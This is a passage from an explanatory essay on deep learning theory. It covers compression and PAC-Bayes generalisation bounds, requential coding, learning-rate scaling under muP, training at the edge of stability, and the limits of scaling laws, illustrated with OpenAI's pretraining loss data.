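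Wilson argues that the choice of programming language hardly matters, because a translator between two languages takes up kilobytes at most, while typical datasets can run to terabytes. But the choice does matter for a dataset of 10,000 photographs, where one extra kilobyte is enough to add about half to the bound.

The file size also depends on whether the labels are random. A random labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images contains about 166,000 bits of information, and no format can shorten it on average. Any file that encodes a network reproducing all the labels must be at least about that long. The formula then gives a bound of at least 107 percentage points, which is vacuous, as it should be when the real gap is 90. The same architecture trained on true labels may compress much further, so the bound, unlike the VC dimension, passes Zhang and colleagues' test.

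PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one network to a spread of networks, Q. The theorist fixes a prior P as before, and the bound becomes

average true error over Q ≤ average training error over Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q. It measures how much information it takes to narrow P down to Q. Suppose the prior allows a weight to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the trained network works equally well wherever that weight lies within a range of width 0.01. The charge for this weight is ln(2/0.01), which is 5.3, or 7.6 bits, whereas storing the weight exactly might take 32 bits. Networks that tolerate imprecise weights are thus cheaper to describe. That is one reason why theorists associate such "flat" solutions with good performance on new data.

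### Flexible models that prefer simple answers

The bound suggests a way of building models that differs from the usual advice to limit what a model can represent. Wilson recommends letting the model represent almost anything while making it prefer some answers to others, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His main example is a polynomial:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J

Training minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty that grows with the power of x:

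loss = misfit + the sum of γ^j × w_j² over all j, with γ greater than 1

If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 incurs a penalty of 2 on x and 32,768 on x¹⁵. When the data lie on a straight line, countless high-order curves also pass through all the points, but the line has by far the smallest penalty. When the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its higher-order terms, despite their larger penalties, to fit the noise exactly. Wilson shows a polynomial of order 150 that fits both kinds of data this way, so by the usual description it exhibits benign overfitting.

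He also compared a plain second-order polynomial, a plain fifteenth-order one, and a fifteenth-order one with the penalty, averaging over 100 fits to data from three functions of different complexity. The penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better at every training set size. Wilson describes similar results for symmetry. Networks with a mild preference for rotational symmetry predicted molecular properties about as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better when the data had the symmetry only approximately or not at all.

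The polynomial is a toy example, so Wilson also repeated the experiment with partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a much older method that puts a prior probability directly on functions, usually favouring smooth ones, and then keeps those that agree with the data. It fitted every training label, right or wrong, and its accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of altered labels rose, as it does for neural networks. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels under the prior, also fell. It corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound, so the bound worsened as accuracy declined.

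These examples show that neural networks aren't the only models that can fit noise and still learn from real data, but not that networks do so for the same reason. Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference into its loss function, and the Gaussian process has an explicit prior. Nobody writes a preference for short descriptions into a neural network, so we have to compress trained networks to find out whether they have one.

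### How the bounds became informative

For a long time nobody could compress networks enough to get non-vacuous bounds. Wilson credits Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with an early success in 2017. Their PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained on handwritten digits were non-vacuous with the true labels and vacuous with noisy ones. The bounds applied to networks whose weights are redrawn at random from a distribution. In 2018 Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to get non-vacuous bounds for networks of the size used on ImageNet. By 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues could guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. Their method trains a short list of numbers that a fixed rule expands into all the weights, so only the list needs storing.

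Language models raised two further difficulties. Their usual loss grows without limit as the probability given to the correct next token approaches zero. Theorists solved this by mixing a small share α of uniform guessing into the predictions. With a vocabulary of V tokens, every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most ln(V/α). The tokens in a document also depend on one another, so later theorems had to allow for examples that are not independent. By 2024 there were non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of weights.

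All these methods trade file size against accuracy. The engineer might get the following results by compressing her network to different sizes (the training errors are invented, while the penalties follow from the formula with 10,000 photographs):

| Compressed size | Training error after compression | Penalty for size | Cap on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bytes | 2% | 53 points | 55% |
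| 100 bytes | 12% | 17 points | 29% |
| 10 bytes | 45% | 5 points | 50% |

She gets the best guarantee for a network that is clearly worse than the one she trained. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) found an extreme case of this on CIFAR-10. They trained a standard image network on half of the training set, then used the other half to learn a small, highly compressed adjustment. An extensive search found that the tightest bound came from adjustments of about 30 bytes, which improved the network only marginally or not at all. The bound capped the error at 20 per cent, but it counted only the 30 bytes and took everything learned from the first half as given. In effect, it tested a network trained on half the data on images from the other half, and it does little to explain how the network came to be good.

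### Requential coding

A compressor that uses bits for every weight also overstates how much large models have learned. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a common way to shrink language models, produces a file that doubles in size when the number of weights doubles, even if the larger model has learned nothing more. Another method, prequential coding, stores the compressed training data instead and lets the recipient repeat the training. Its file grows with the data and includes all the unpredictable detail from which the model learned nothing.

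In July 2026, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, proposed a method that avoids both costs. It uses two models with the same architecture and the same starting weights, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on real text, while the student trains only on text that it has generated itself:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text, using a random number generator whose seed the recipient also knows.
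2. A selection rule picks one candidate in such a way that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution, as if the teacher had written them.
3. The file records only the number of the chosen candidate.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

A recipient who has the starting weights, the seed and the list of numbers can replay the student's whole training without the teacher or the real text. Encoding each choice takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits, so the file grows only where the two models disagree. If both models give "cat" and "dog" a probability of one half each as the next word, the word adds no bits, whereas prequential coding would use one. If the teacher gives "dog" a probability of one and the student gives it one eighth, the word adds 3 bits. Each batch also adds a small overhead, which is negligible when the batch contains hundreds of thousands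 of tokens.

For models with 100 million weights, the method used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as prequential coding. The file sizes also changed as Wilson's account requires. When Qiu and colleagues fixed a target loss, larger models needed fewer bits to reach it, even though the largest had about a hundred times as many weights as the smallest. Averaging the predictions of up to eight models reduced the number of bits further.

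They then put the file sizes into a bound for language models from 2025. Leaving out a term that depends on how much the loss varies, it is

gap ≤ C × ln V + √(2C), where C = (file size in bits × ln 2) / (number of training tokens)

For a model with 247 million weights, trained on web pages split into single characters from a set of 96, the certified gap was 0.26 nats, the unit of loss based on natural logarithms. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives the correct next character is therefore at least 77 per cent as high on new text as on its training text. The model had 20 training characters per weight, which is roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

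Four-bit rounding cannot match this. At 20 characters per weight, the formula gives a gap of at least 1.16 nats for a model of any size, even if we generously assume that rounding doesn't harm its predictions. To certify 0.26 nats, the requential file must have used at most about half a bit per weight.

The difference is greater when the amount of data stays fixed. With 2 billion characters, four-bit rounding adds at least 0.08 nats to the bound for a model with 1.7 million weights and at least 2.4 nats for one with 247 million. Over the same range, the requential bound on the total loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats. Guessing at random among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats.

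This is the basis for the claim that larger models provably generalise better on the same data, which is slightly stronger than the result. A lower cap on the larger model's loss does not prove that its loss is lower, although the measured test loss also fell in these experiments. The theorem does rule out the possibility that the larger models reached a lower training loss by storing so much more about the training text that the guarantee got worse. Qiu and colleagues also found that when data and weights grow together, the file size per weight shrinks as a power law, excluding the smallest models. If that trend continued indefinitely, the certified gap would vanish, but that is an extrapolation.

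The method does well on parts of the interventionist test. When the team trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, training loss kept falling but the file grew faster, and the bound was best after about one pass. The code therefore predicts that repetition leads to overfitting. The file was small for a model trained on random strings, larger for one trained on images, and largest for one trained on text, so its size reflects how much there was to learn. However, the team found all this by training the models and measuring, which took 2.33 times the usual compute. The theory did not predict the length of any file in advance.

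Nobody has produced such a file in full at this scale, either. If a batch takes 1,000 bits to encode, finding the right candidate would mean searching through about 2^1000 of them. Qiu and colleagues instead let the teacher generate the batches directly and calculate how long the file would have been. This is enough for the theorem, which requires only that a short code exists. But the guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher that learned from the real text.

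### Guarantees for the network in use

That last limitation is an example of a general objection to compression bounds, which is that a guarantee about a compressed network is of little use to an engineer who deploys the original. Than and Phan (2025) raise this objection in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, noting that usually nothing controls the relation between a network and its compressed version.

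Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that being able to compress a network helps explain why it generalises. He adds that the newest bounds for language models do not restrict the weights to a short list of values. But those bounds still rely on rounding the weights, and the loss of accuracy can be large. The compressed network that Bazinet and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10 had a test error of 15 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for the network they cared about.

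Bazinet and colleagues therefore measure the difference between the two. If the original network gets an image wrong, then either the substitute gets it wrong too or the two networks disagree about it. It follows that

error of the original ≤ error of the substitute + rate of disagreement

A compression bound caps the first term on the right. The second requires no labels, only a set of images that neither network trained on, and elementary statistics gives a tight upper limit. The resulting guarantees hold with 99 per cent confidence for the original network, exactly as trained:

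| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error of the original | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Cap, using a compressed substitute | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Cap, using a PAC-Bayes substitute | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Cap, using a substitute trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Cap from a bound based on weight size, no substitute | 300 million % | 4 × 10²¹ % |

The new bound is far tighter than the older one. But the tightest bounds come from a substitute network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, which makes them holdout bounds with no penalty for complexity. On CIFAR-10, the team measured disagreement between the two networks on about 9,000 images. If it had used the labels of those images, it could have bounded the original network's error at about 6.4 per cent by counting that network's mistakes. The method is useful where labels are expensive. It explains nothing beyond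 what the substitute's own bound explains, because all it adds is the observation that the two networks agree.

Than and Phan claim a bound that applies to the trained network itself, not a substitute for it. They divide the space of images into 200 regions. The bound is the network's training error plus an amount that depends on how the training images are spread over the regions. They report non-vacuous bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks. For one large vision transformer with a test error of 20.3 per cent, the bound is 30.0 per cent.

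The random-label experiment shows that this theorem cannot be correct as stated. With the best division into regions, the theorem adds 26.5 percentage points to the training error, whatever the network or the labels. Inception V3 fitted random ImageNet labels with a training error of 4.8 per cent, so the theorem would cap its test error at about 31 per cent, but the actual test error was 99.9 per cent. Bazinet and colleagues, who accepted the bound as valid, found it almost useless in their own setting, where it capped the error at 87 per cent on MNIST and 91 per cent on CIFAR-10.

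In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) try to compress a language model's activations instead of its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Their bound increases with the number of dictionary features the model uses across a dataset, and it adds the difference in loss between the model with the rewritten activations and the original. They report non-vacuous guarantees for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B with about 50,000 evaluation samples.

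The model and the dictionary are both fixed before they are evaluated on held-out text, so the first step of the proof above applies directly to the original model, without a complexity penalty. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that this would give a tighter bound, but they defend theirs as a source of structural insight. However, the guarantee for the original model would hold no matter how many features the model used, so their bound does not show that the model works because it uses few features.

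### Why training finds networks with short descriptions

A compression bound can show that a network with a short description will do well on new data, but not why training produced such a network when the architecture allows so many others. Wilson calls larger networks' stronger bias toward simple solutions a "fascinating open question". He suggests that weight settings that give simple functions may occupy far more of the space of possible weights than settings that overfit, and increasingly so as networks grow. If so, almost any method of fitting the data would find a simple function. In support, he cites an experiment in which gradient descent on the full training set did nearly as well as the usual stochastic version, and another study in which drawing weights at random until some fit the data also did nearly as well.

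Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turned this idea into a theorem in October 2026. They study what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which picks a network at random from all those that fit the data, with no preference for simplicity. The large network has W units per layer and D layers, replaces negative numbers with zero, and has weights between −M and M, where M is at least 1. The theorem makes these assumptions:

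- The inputs are independent draws from one source. Each consists of p numbers between −X and X.
- The labels contain no noise. Each is exactly f(x) for some fixed function f, which returns s numbers.
- Some smaller network, with w units per layer and d layers, comes within τ/2 of f on every possible input. Here w is less than W, d is at most D, and the small network's weights also lie between −M and M.
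- The learning rule draws the large network's weights uniformly from all settings whose outputs come within τ of every training label.

The conclusion concerns the probability that the chosen network's output on a new input misses f by more than τ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the draw, it is less than

(C₀ × w × W × D × ln q + ln(1/δ)) / n

where C₀ is a constant that grows in proportion to p and s, and

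ln q ≤ (d + 2) × ln(16 M w D (pX + 2) × max(1, 1/τ))

The proof compares two volumes in the space of all weight settings. The first is the volume of large networks that imitate the small one. Each imitation contains a copy of the small network in w units of each layer, and the remaining units have such negative offsets that they always output zero. The weights on the outputs of those remaining units can then take any value. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, only about 1 per cent of the weights in a typical layer have to be nearly right. The imitations therefore fill a sizeable volume, and all of them fit the data.

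The second volume consists of bad networks that fit the data by luck. A network that disagrees with f on a fraction t of inputs has a probability of at most e^(−tn) of fitting n examples. As n grows, the volume of these lucky networks shrinks exponentially while the volume of networks that imitate f stays the same, so a random draw from the networks that fit the data almost certainly avoids the bad ones. The argument resembles the countable hypothesis bound, with the architecture determining the prior. A function that many weight settings produce has a high prior probability, and hence a short description.

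Earlier proofs of this kind mostly required weights to come from a fixed list of values. With continuous weights, exact copies of the small network have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang let each copied weight vary slightly. The resulting errors can multiply from layer to layer, which produces the factor of d + 2.

Doubling the width W roughly quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the leading term of the bound. This helps explain why a needlessly large network does less harm than parameter counting suggests, but not why larger networks do better, since the bound still rises with W. The bound is also vacuous at realistic sizes. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000, D = 10, p = 10, M = X = 1 and τ = 0.01, the network has 9 million weights. Even if C₀ were only 1, it would take more than 7 million examples to bring the bound below 100 per cent.

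A second theorem covers the case where an adversary alters m of the labels by a limited amount. It requires a wider network, a larger M and a mild condition on how the inputs are spread out. The bound then gains a term of order W × m/n. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong and the network is 1,000 units wide, that term is about 10 before the remaining factors are included, which makes the bound too large to guarantee anything.

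Madhow and Wang regard the unrealistic learning rule as the main limitation of their work. The rule draws uniformly from all the networks that fit the data, which nobody can do for a large dataset, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent behaves like such a draw. The theorem also assumes that a small network can perform the task. Whether one exists for photographs or language depends on the data, so a theorem about architecture cannot establish it.

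## The case for a predictive theory of training

Madhow and Wang had to assume a random draw from the networks that fit the data, because nobody can yet calculate which of those networks gradient descent would reach. Simon and colleagues want to start with that calculation. In April 2026 they argued that an explanation of deep learning will come from studying the training process, as mechanics studies moving bodies. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics" and say that work towards it favours "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds".

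A worst-case bound has to hold for every set of photographs the engineer could have collected. A bound of 301 per cent on the error does hold, but no experiment could contradict it, because the error can't exceed 100 per cent. An average-case theory instead predicts the error of a typical run. If it predicts 4 per cent and she measures 9, the theory is wrong.

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier shows the appeal of this approach. The tightest two-sided uniform convergence bound for it is close to 100 percentage points, but a short calculation about typical noise gives its actual error, about one in 25,000. However, a theory of typical cases can fail on unusual ones. Simon and colleagues expect theirs to break down for many small or handcrafted systems, and they accept this limitation to get a simple account of the networks people use.

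They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is on its way:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If one leaves out the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, a deep network becomes a chain of matrix multiplications. From suitable starting weights, it learns the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs first and the weaker ones later.
- Networks often become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity, as a gas does when the number of molecules is very large.
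- Simple empirical laws connect large-scale measurements, such as a model's loss and the computing power used to train it.
- Theorists can work out the effects of some training settings separately from everything else. For example, an engineer who doubles both the learning rate and the batch size, and halves the number of steps, gets nearly the same course of training with stochastic gradient descent.
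- Very different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into almost identical pictures.

The last of these is a reason to look for a common explanation, but it is not itself part of one. The others include predictions, some of them good.

Simon and colleagues think there are important principles in both the statistical view, on which networks prefer simple functions, and the view that learning is compression. But they object that neither view specifies how the architecture, the data and the training steps produce the simplicity or the compression. The engineer can conclude from Wilson's bound that a network with a short file will do well on new photographs. To add to this, learning mechanics would have to let her predict before training how short the file will be, and it can't do that yet. Simon and colleagues' own list of open problems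 includes whether networks minimise some measure of complexity, and which one.

### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

The width of a layer is the number of units in it. The mathematics is simpler in the limit of infinite width, but the result depends on how the weights and training steps shrink as the width grows.

Take a network whose last hidden layer has n units, with activations h₁ to hₙ, and whose output is

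f = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

Suppose a training step needs to raise f. It pushes each activation up if its weight v is positive and down if v is negative, so all the changes add up instead of cancelling. If each activation moves by an amount a, then

change in f ≈ n × typical size of v × a

The usual rule for starting weights makes v about 1/√n. With 10,000 units, that is 0.01. If every activation moved by 1, the output would change by 100, which is far too much. There are two ways to bring the change down to about 1:

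| | Typical size of v | Movement of each activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features ("lazy") | 0.01, or 1/√n | 0.01, or 1/√n | 1 |
| Learned features ("rich") | 0.0001, or 1/n | 1 | 1 |

The output changes by the same amount in the lazy and rich versions. But as the network gets wider, the change in the activations shrinks toward zero in the lazy version and stays the same size in the rich one.

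Theorists solved the lazy version first. Because the weights hardly move, they could replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its starting weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + (gradient of f at w₀) · (w − w₀)

For a squared-error loss and small steps, training then amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of features. The exact solution depends on a function called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Theorists can use this kernel to calculate the expected test error and reproduce double descent. They have also proved that training converges and derived non-trivial generalisation bounds.

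Those theorems are correct, but they describe a network that never learns features. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan calls the theory beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn", and notes that real networks of modest width have outperformed their tangent kernels. Simon and colleagues add that a network with fixed features often needs far more data than a real one. The theory may still be a fair description of fine-tuning, in which engineers slightly adjust a trained language model for a new task.

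In 2018, several groups worked out the rich version for networks with one hidden layer, and others later extended it to any depth. The rich version is harder to solve because the features change during training, but it led to what Chan calls perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory.

### How the learning rate depends on width

That application is maximal update parameterisation (μP). Greg Yang and his collaborators developed it to work out what learning rate an engineer should use for a wide network once she has found a good one for a narrow network.

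In a simple version of the calculation, the network is trained with the Adam optimiser and a hidden unit computes the weighted sum y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. With the usual starting weights, y is initially about as large as the inputs.

The gradient for each weight is the gradient for y multiplied by that weight's input. In its simplest form, Adam ignores the size of the gradient and moves every weight by η in the downhill direction. The direction for w₁ therefore depends on the sign of x₁, and likewise for the others. When the network sees the same input again, each product Δw × x has the same sign, and nothing cancels:

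change in y = ± η × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) = ± η × n × average size of the inputs

With 1,000 inputs of typical size 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes y by about 1. With 10,000 inputs, the same learning rate changes y by about 10, which swamps the original signal. Keeping the change constant requires

η = η₀ / n

where η₀ doesn't depend on the width. The same reasoning covers a second photograph that resembles the first, since part of the sum still adds up in proportion to n.

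Theorists write the general rule for the learning rate as η = η₀ × (width)^c and look for the right c. For these hidden weights under Adam, c is −1. A larger exponent, such as −½, would make the activations explode as the network widened, while a smaller one, such as −2, would make them stop changing during training. At −1, each layer learns as fast as it can without the activations exploding, which is why the method is called "maximal update".

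Other weights need their own exponents. The number of pixels entering the first layer of an image classifier doesn't grow with the network's width, so that layer's learning rate can stay fixed. The output weights also need a learning rate proportional to 1/n, and their initial size is 1/n, as in the rich version above. Plain gradient descent has different exponents because its steps depend on the size of the gradient.

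The engineer can now try many values of η₀ on a network 250 units wide and use the best one at a width of 8,000, where the hidden learning rate will be 32 times smaller. Simon and colleagues describe a test by Yang's team on transformers of different widths, trained on the WikiText-2 text collection. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under conventional settings but stayed nearly constant under μP. An experiment on a small model therefore predicted a good setting for a larger one that takes more compute to train.

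The theory does not fully account for this success, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. The derivation concerns widths approaching infinity, while engineers use widths far smaller than the number of training examples. Transfer is useful only if the best η₀ stabilizes at widths small enough to test with little compute, and the infinite-width limit does not determine how soon that happens. Later work suggests that a few statistics of the weight matrices stabilize early as width grows and largely determine the best settings, which would partly explain why transfer works at practical widths.

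How to scale depth is less settled than how to scale width. In a residual network, one can multiply each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth, and both give a sensible limit as layers are added. Transformers scaled in these two ways end up with qualitatively different solutions, and theorists do not yet know which limit matters more.

### Whether μP is a guarantee or an explanation

The derivation of μP resembles the one for starting weights, but it deals with the training step instead of the initial signal. It doesn't involve the labels, so μP, like the architectural guarantees, cannot explain why the engineer's network does well on new photographs. One reader of Chan's post dismissed it as "just solving for the values of the parameters that keep activation magnitudes stable".

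That description leaves out a step, because the stability condition alone does not determine which of the two limits a network reaches. Frozen-feature networks also keep their activations stable, and Yang's analysis found that every scaling under which training neither explodes nor stalls leads to one limit or the other. Theorists choose μP because most tasks require a network to learn features, a fact about how networks succeed that does not follow from the algebra.

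μP also does well on the interventionist test within its range. It gives a numerical answer to the question of what happens to the best learning rate when the width doubles, and experiments have confirmed the answer. As a guarantee it is weak, since a statement about infinite width promises nothing about a network 8,000 units wide. Its value lies in a correct account of one part of training, which engineers can use as a design guide.

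### Training past the stability limit

Classical optimisation theory has a stability condition for whether gradient descent settles at the bottom of a valley in the loss or bounces out of it. This condition is separate from the three properties called "stability" so far.

For a single weight x and a loss of ½Sx², where S is the curvature of the valley, the gradient is Sx. Each step gives

new x = (1 − ηS) × x

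With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the multiplier is −0.5, and x changes sign at each step while shrinking towards zero. With a curvature of 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 100 steps x is nearly 14,000 times as large as at the start. x stops shrinking when the multiplier reaches −1, which happens at a curvature of S = 2/η, or 200 in this example.

The curvature of a network's loss varies with direction in weight space, and the largest curvature is called the sharpness. If the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and each step follows the exact gradient, classical theory guarantees that the loss falls at every step. This guarantee might seem to explain why training works.

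Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10, using every image at each step and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness climbed until it passed 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate with growing size, and the loss went up, as the classical calculation predicts. But the sharpness then dropped back below 200 and the oscillations shrank, so training did not diverge. This pattern continued for the rest of the run, with the sharpness hovering around 200 while the loss fell over the long term. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

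The classical calculation misses what happens when the curvature itself depends on the weights. A loss with only two weights is enough to show the effect:

loss = ½ × y × x² − c × y

This describes a valley. The weight x measures the distance from the valley floor, and y sets the curvature of the walls. The floor slopes downhill as y increases, so gradient descent moves into ever narrower parts of the valley. Since the gradient with respect to y is ½x² − c, each step changes y by

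η × (c − ½x²)

While x is close to zero, y grows by ηc per step. Once y passes 2/η, x begins to bounce between the valley's walls, further each time. Displacement to either side increases x², and when x² exceeds 2c, y starts to fall. The bouncing therefore moves the network back to a wider part of the valley, where the bounces die down. The growth and fall of y balance when the average of x² is 2c.

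The same thing happens in a full network. At a distance x from the valley floor, in the direction of greatest curvature, the gradient contains an extra term of ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness. Oscillation therefore reduces the network's sharpness. Alex Damian and others worked this out for the case where the curvature is too large in only one direction.

Following each bounce is much harder when several directions oscillate at once, because they interact and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the average path. In the simplest case it follows

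average change per step = −η × (gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness)

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. They find σ² by requiring that it be just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising above 2/η. For the two-weight loss, this gives 2c, as before.

They call the resulting path a central flow. In the experiment it stayed close to the network's actual weights over thousands of steps, while the standard approximation, which ignores the oscillations, drifted steadily away. The formula for σ² also matched the measured size of the oscillations. The method made accurate predictions for several other architectures and for RMSProp, an optimiser similar to Adam.

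The central flow also explains how a network can improve while its loss goes up. The loss along the smooth path always falls, but the measured loss also includes an amount due to the bouncing. In the two-weight example, the smooth path stops because the only way downhill also sharpens the valley. But a real network has many other directions, and the flow removes only the part of the gradient that would increase the sharpness.

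This account predicts that if the engineer halves the learning rate to 0.005, the sharpness will level off near 400 instead of 200. Simon and colleagues report that in tests on three architectures with a range of learning rates, the sharpness was at or just above 2/η. The engineer therefore can't easily restore the classical guarantee by taking smaller steps, because in these tests the sharpness rose to the new limit.

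The classical theorem is still true, but real training does not meet its condition. Training works because of a feedback effect that the theorem leaves out, and researchers found that effect by examining runs that violated the bound.

The explanation has gaps. Cohen and colleagues derived the flow informally and assumed, based on experiments, that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness tends to rise in the first place. The theory covers training on the full dataset at every step. Similar behaviour occurs with the random batches used in practice, but extending the theory to them is an open problem. The theory describes how a network reaches a low training loss, whatever the labels are, but Simon and colleagues list as unsolved why a push towards lower curvature sometimes improves performance on new data.

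### Where a scaling law stops

Scaling laws are the best-known predictions in the programme. They describe how the test loss of a family of models falls as engineers increase the model's size, the training data or the computing power:

loss ≈ A × (compute)^(−α)

If α were 0.05, ten times the computing power would lower the loss by about 11 per cent. An engineer can fit A and α using small models and estimate the loss of a larger one before paying to train it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for this kind of forecast. He led the 2020 study that made scaling laws well known and is now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic.

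Scaling laws are still empirical regularities. Theorists have proposed explanations based on the structure of the data, but Simon and colleagues concede that no theory can reliably predict the scaling exponent α in realistic settings. Without such a theory, it is hard to tell in advance where a law will stop applying.

Data from OpenAI show the difficulty. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out sample of its own code. Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. On these lines, the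 loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

With A and α fixed, a single scaling law could produce this break only if the logarithm of compute suddenly began to grow at least 7.1 times as fast as before. If compute had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold every year. If it had been growing by 20 per cent a year, it would have to grow about 3.6-fold. The chart plots loss against release date, not compute, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

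One commentator, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks much of the break has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research and a backlog of computing power took effect at about the same time. He offers this as the default hypothesis, not an established fact.

Measurement may also explain part of the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction earlier progress would look slower than it was. The held-out sample was also small, though Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

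A law fitted to one way of building models does not predict the effect of switching to a better one. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated the gains from such changes by training small models with the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score on a set of benchmarks by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a forecast based on the 2019 recipe would overstate the compute needed in 2025 by a factor of about 44.

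Even an accurate forecast of loss leaves out much of what people want to know. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

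### Whether the programme aims too low

Chan reviewed Simon and colleagues' paper soon after it appeared. He found its case that there will be some theory more convincing than its case that the theory will be broad or useful. He thought the programme had mostly explained findings that people already knew about. He granted that μP was an exception, but added that one could also find its rules by trial and error or from a toy model.

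He also thought learning mechanics was less ambitious than the paper's title, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, suggests. A theory of average quantities would not reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network. Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They leave the inner workings of individual networks to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, and compare their own work to physics. They expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, and argue that theories of small parts, such as the choice of learning rate, are useful in the meantime. They also agree with those who want a theory of data, and count it as part of the project.

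A few days later, Chan partly retracted his criticism. He had thought of μP as the work of one exceptional person, Greg Yang, and so as poor evidence of progress in the field as a whole. On rereading the literature, he found that Yang had built on earlier work by a team at Google Brain, who had studied how signals travel forwards and backwards through very wide networks with random weights. At infinite width, the weighted sums in each layer follow a bell curve, and a formula gives the curve's spread in each layer from its spread in the layer before. Yang generalized special cases like this into a theory that also covers training. Chan concluded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that came true in practice.

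This gives some reason to expect more such results, but it does not change what the existing ones are about. Chan still considers it far from established that a theory will explain why overparameterised networks generalise, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn. He thinks the work on infinite width does not help solve the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful about explaining generalisation, but they too list the apparent preference for simple functions as an open problem, which they expect learning mechanics to solve within the next decade.

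## Whether demonstrated reliability makes explanation unnecessary

With a holdout test, the engineer can bound how often her network is wrong without any theory of training. This bound is usually better than a theoretical one, which weakens the case for offering theoretical bounds as certificates. The test equally weakens the claim that nobody can rely on a network without understanding it.

### What a test on new photographs establishes

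Suppose the engineer keeps 10,000 labelled photographs out of training, and the finished network gets 400 of them wrong. The observed error is 4 per cent. The true error is the rate she would find if she could test every photograph from the same source. Training did not use the test photographs, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the finished network:

probability that the two rates differ by t or more ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

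The factor of 2 is there because the observed rate can be too high or too low. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives

t = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) ) = √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136

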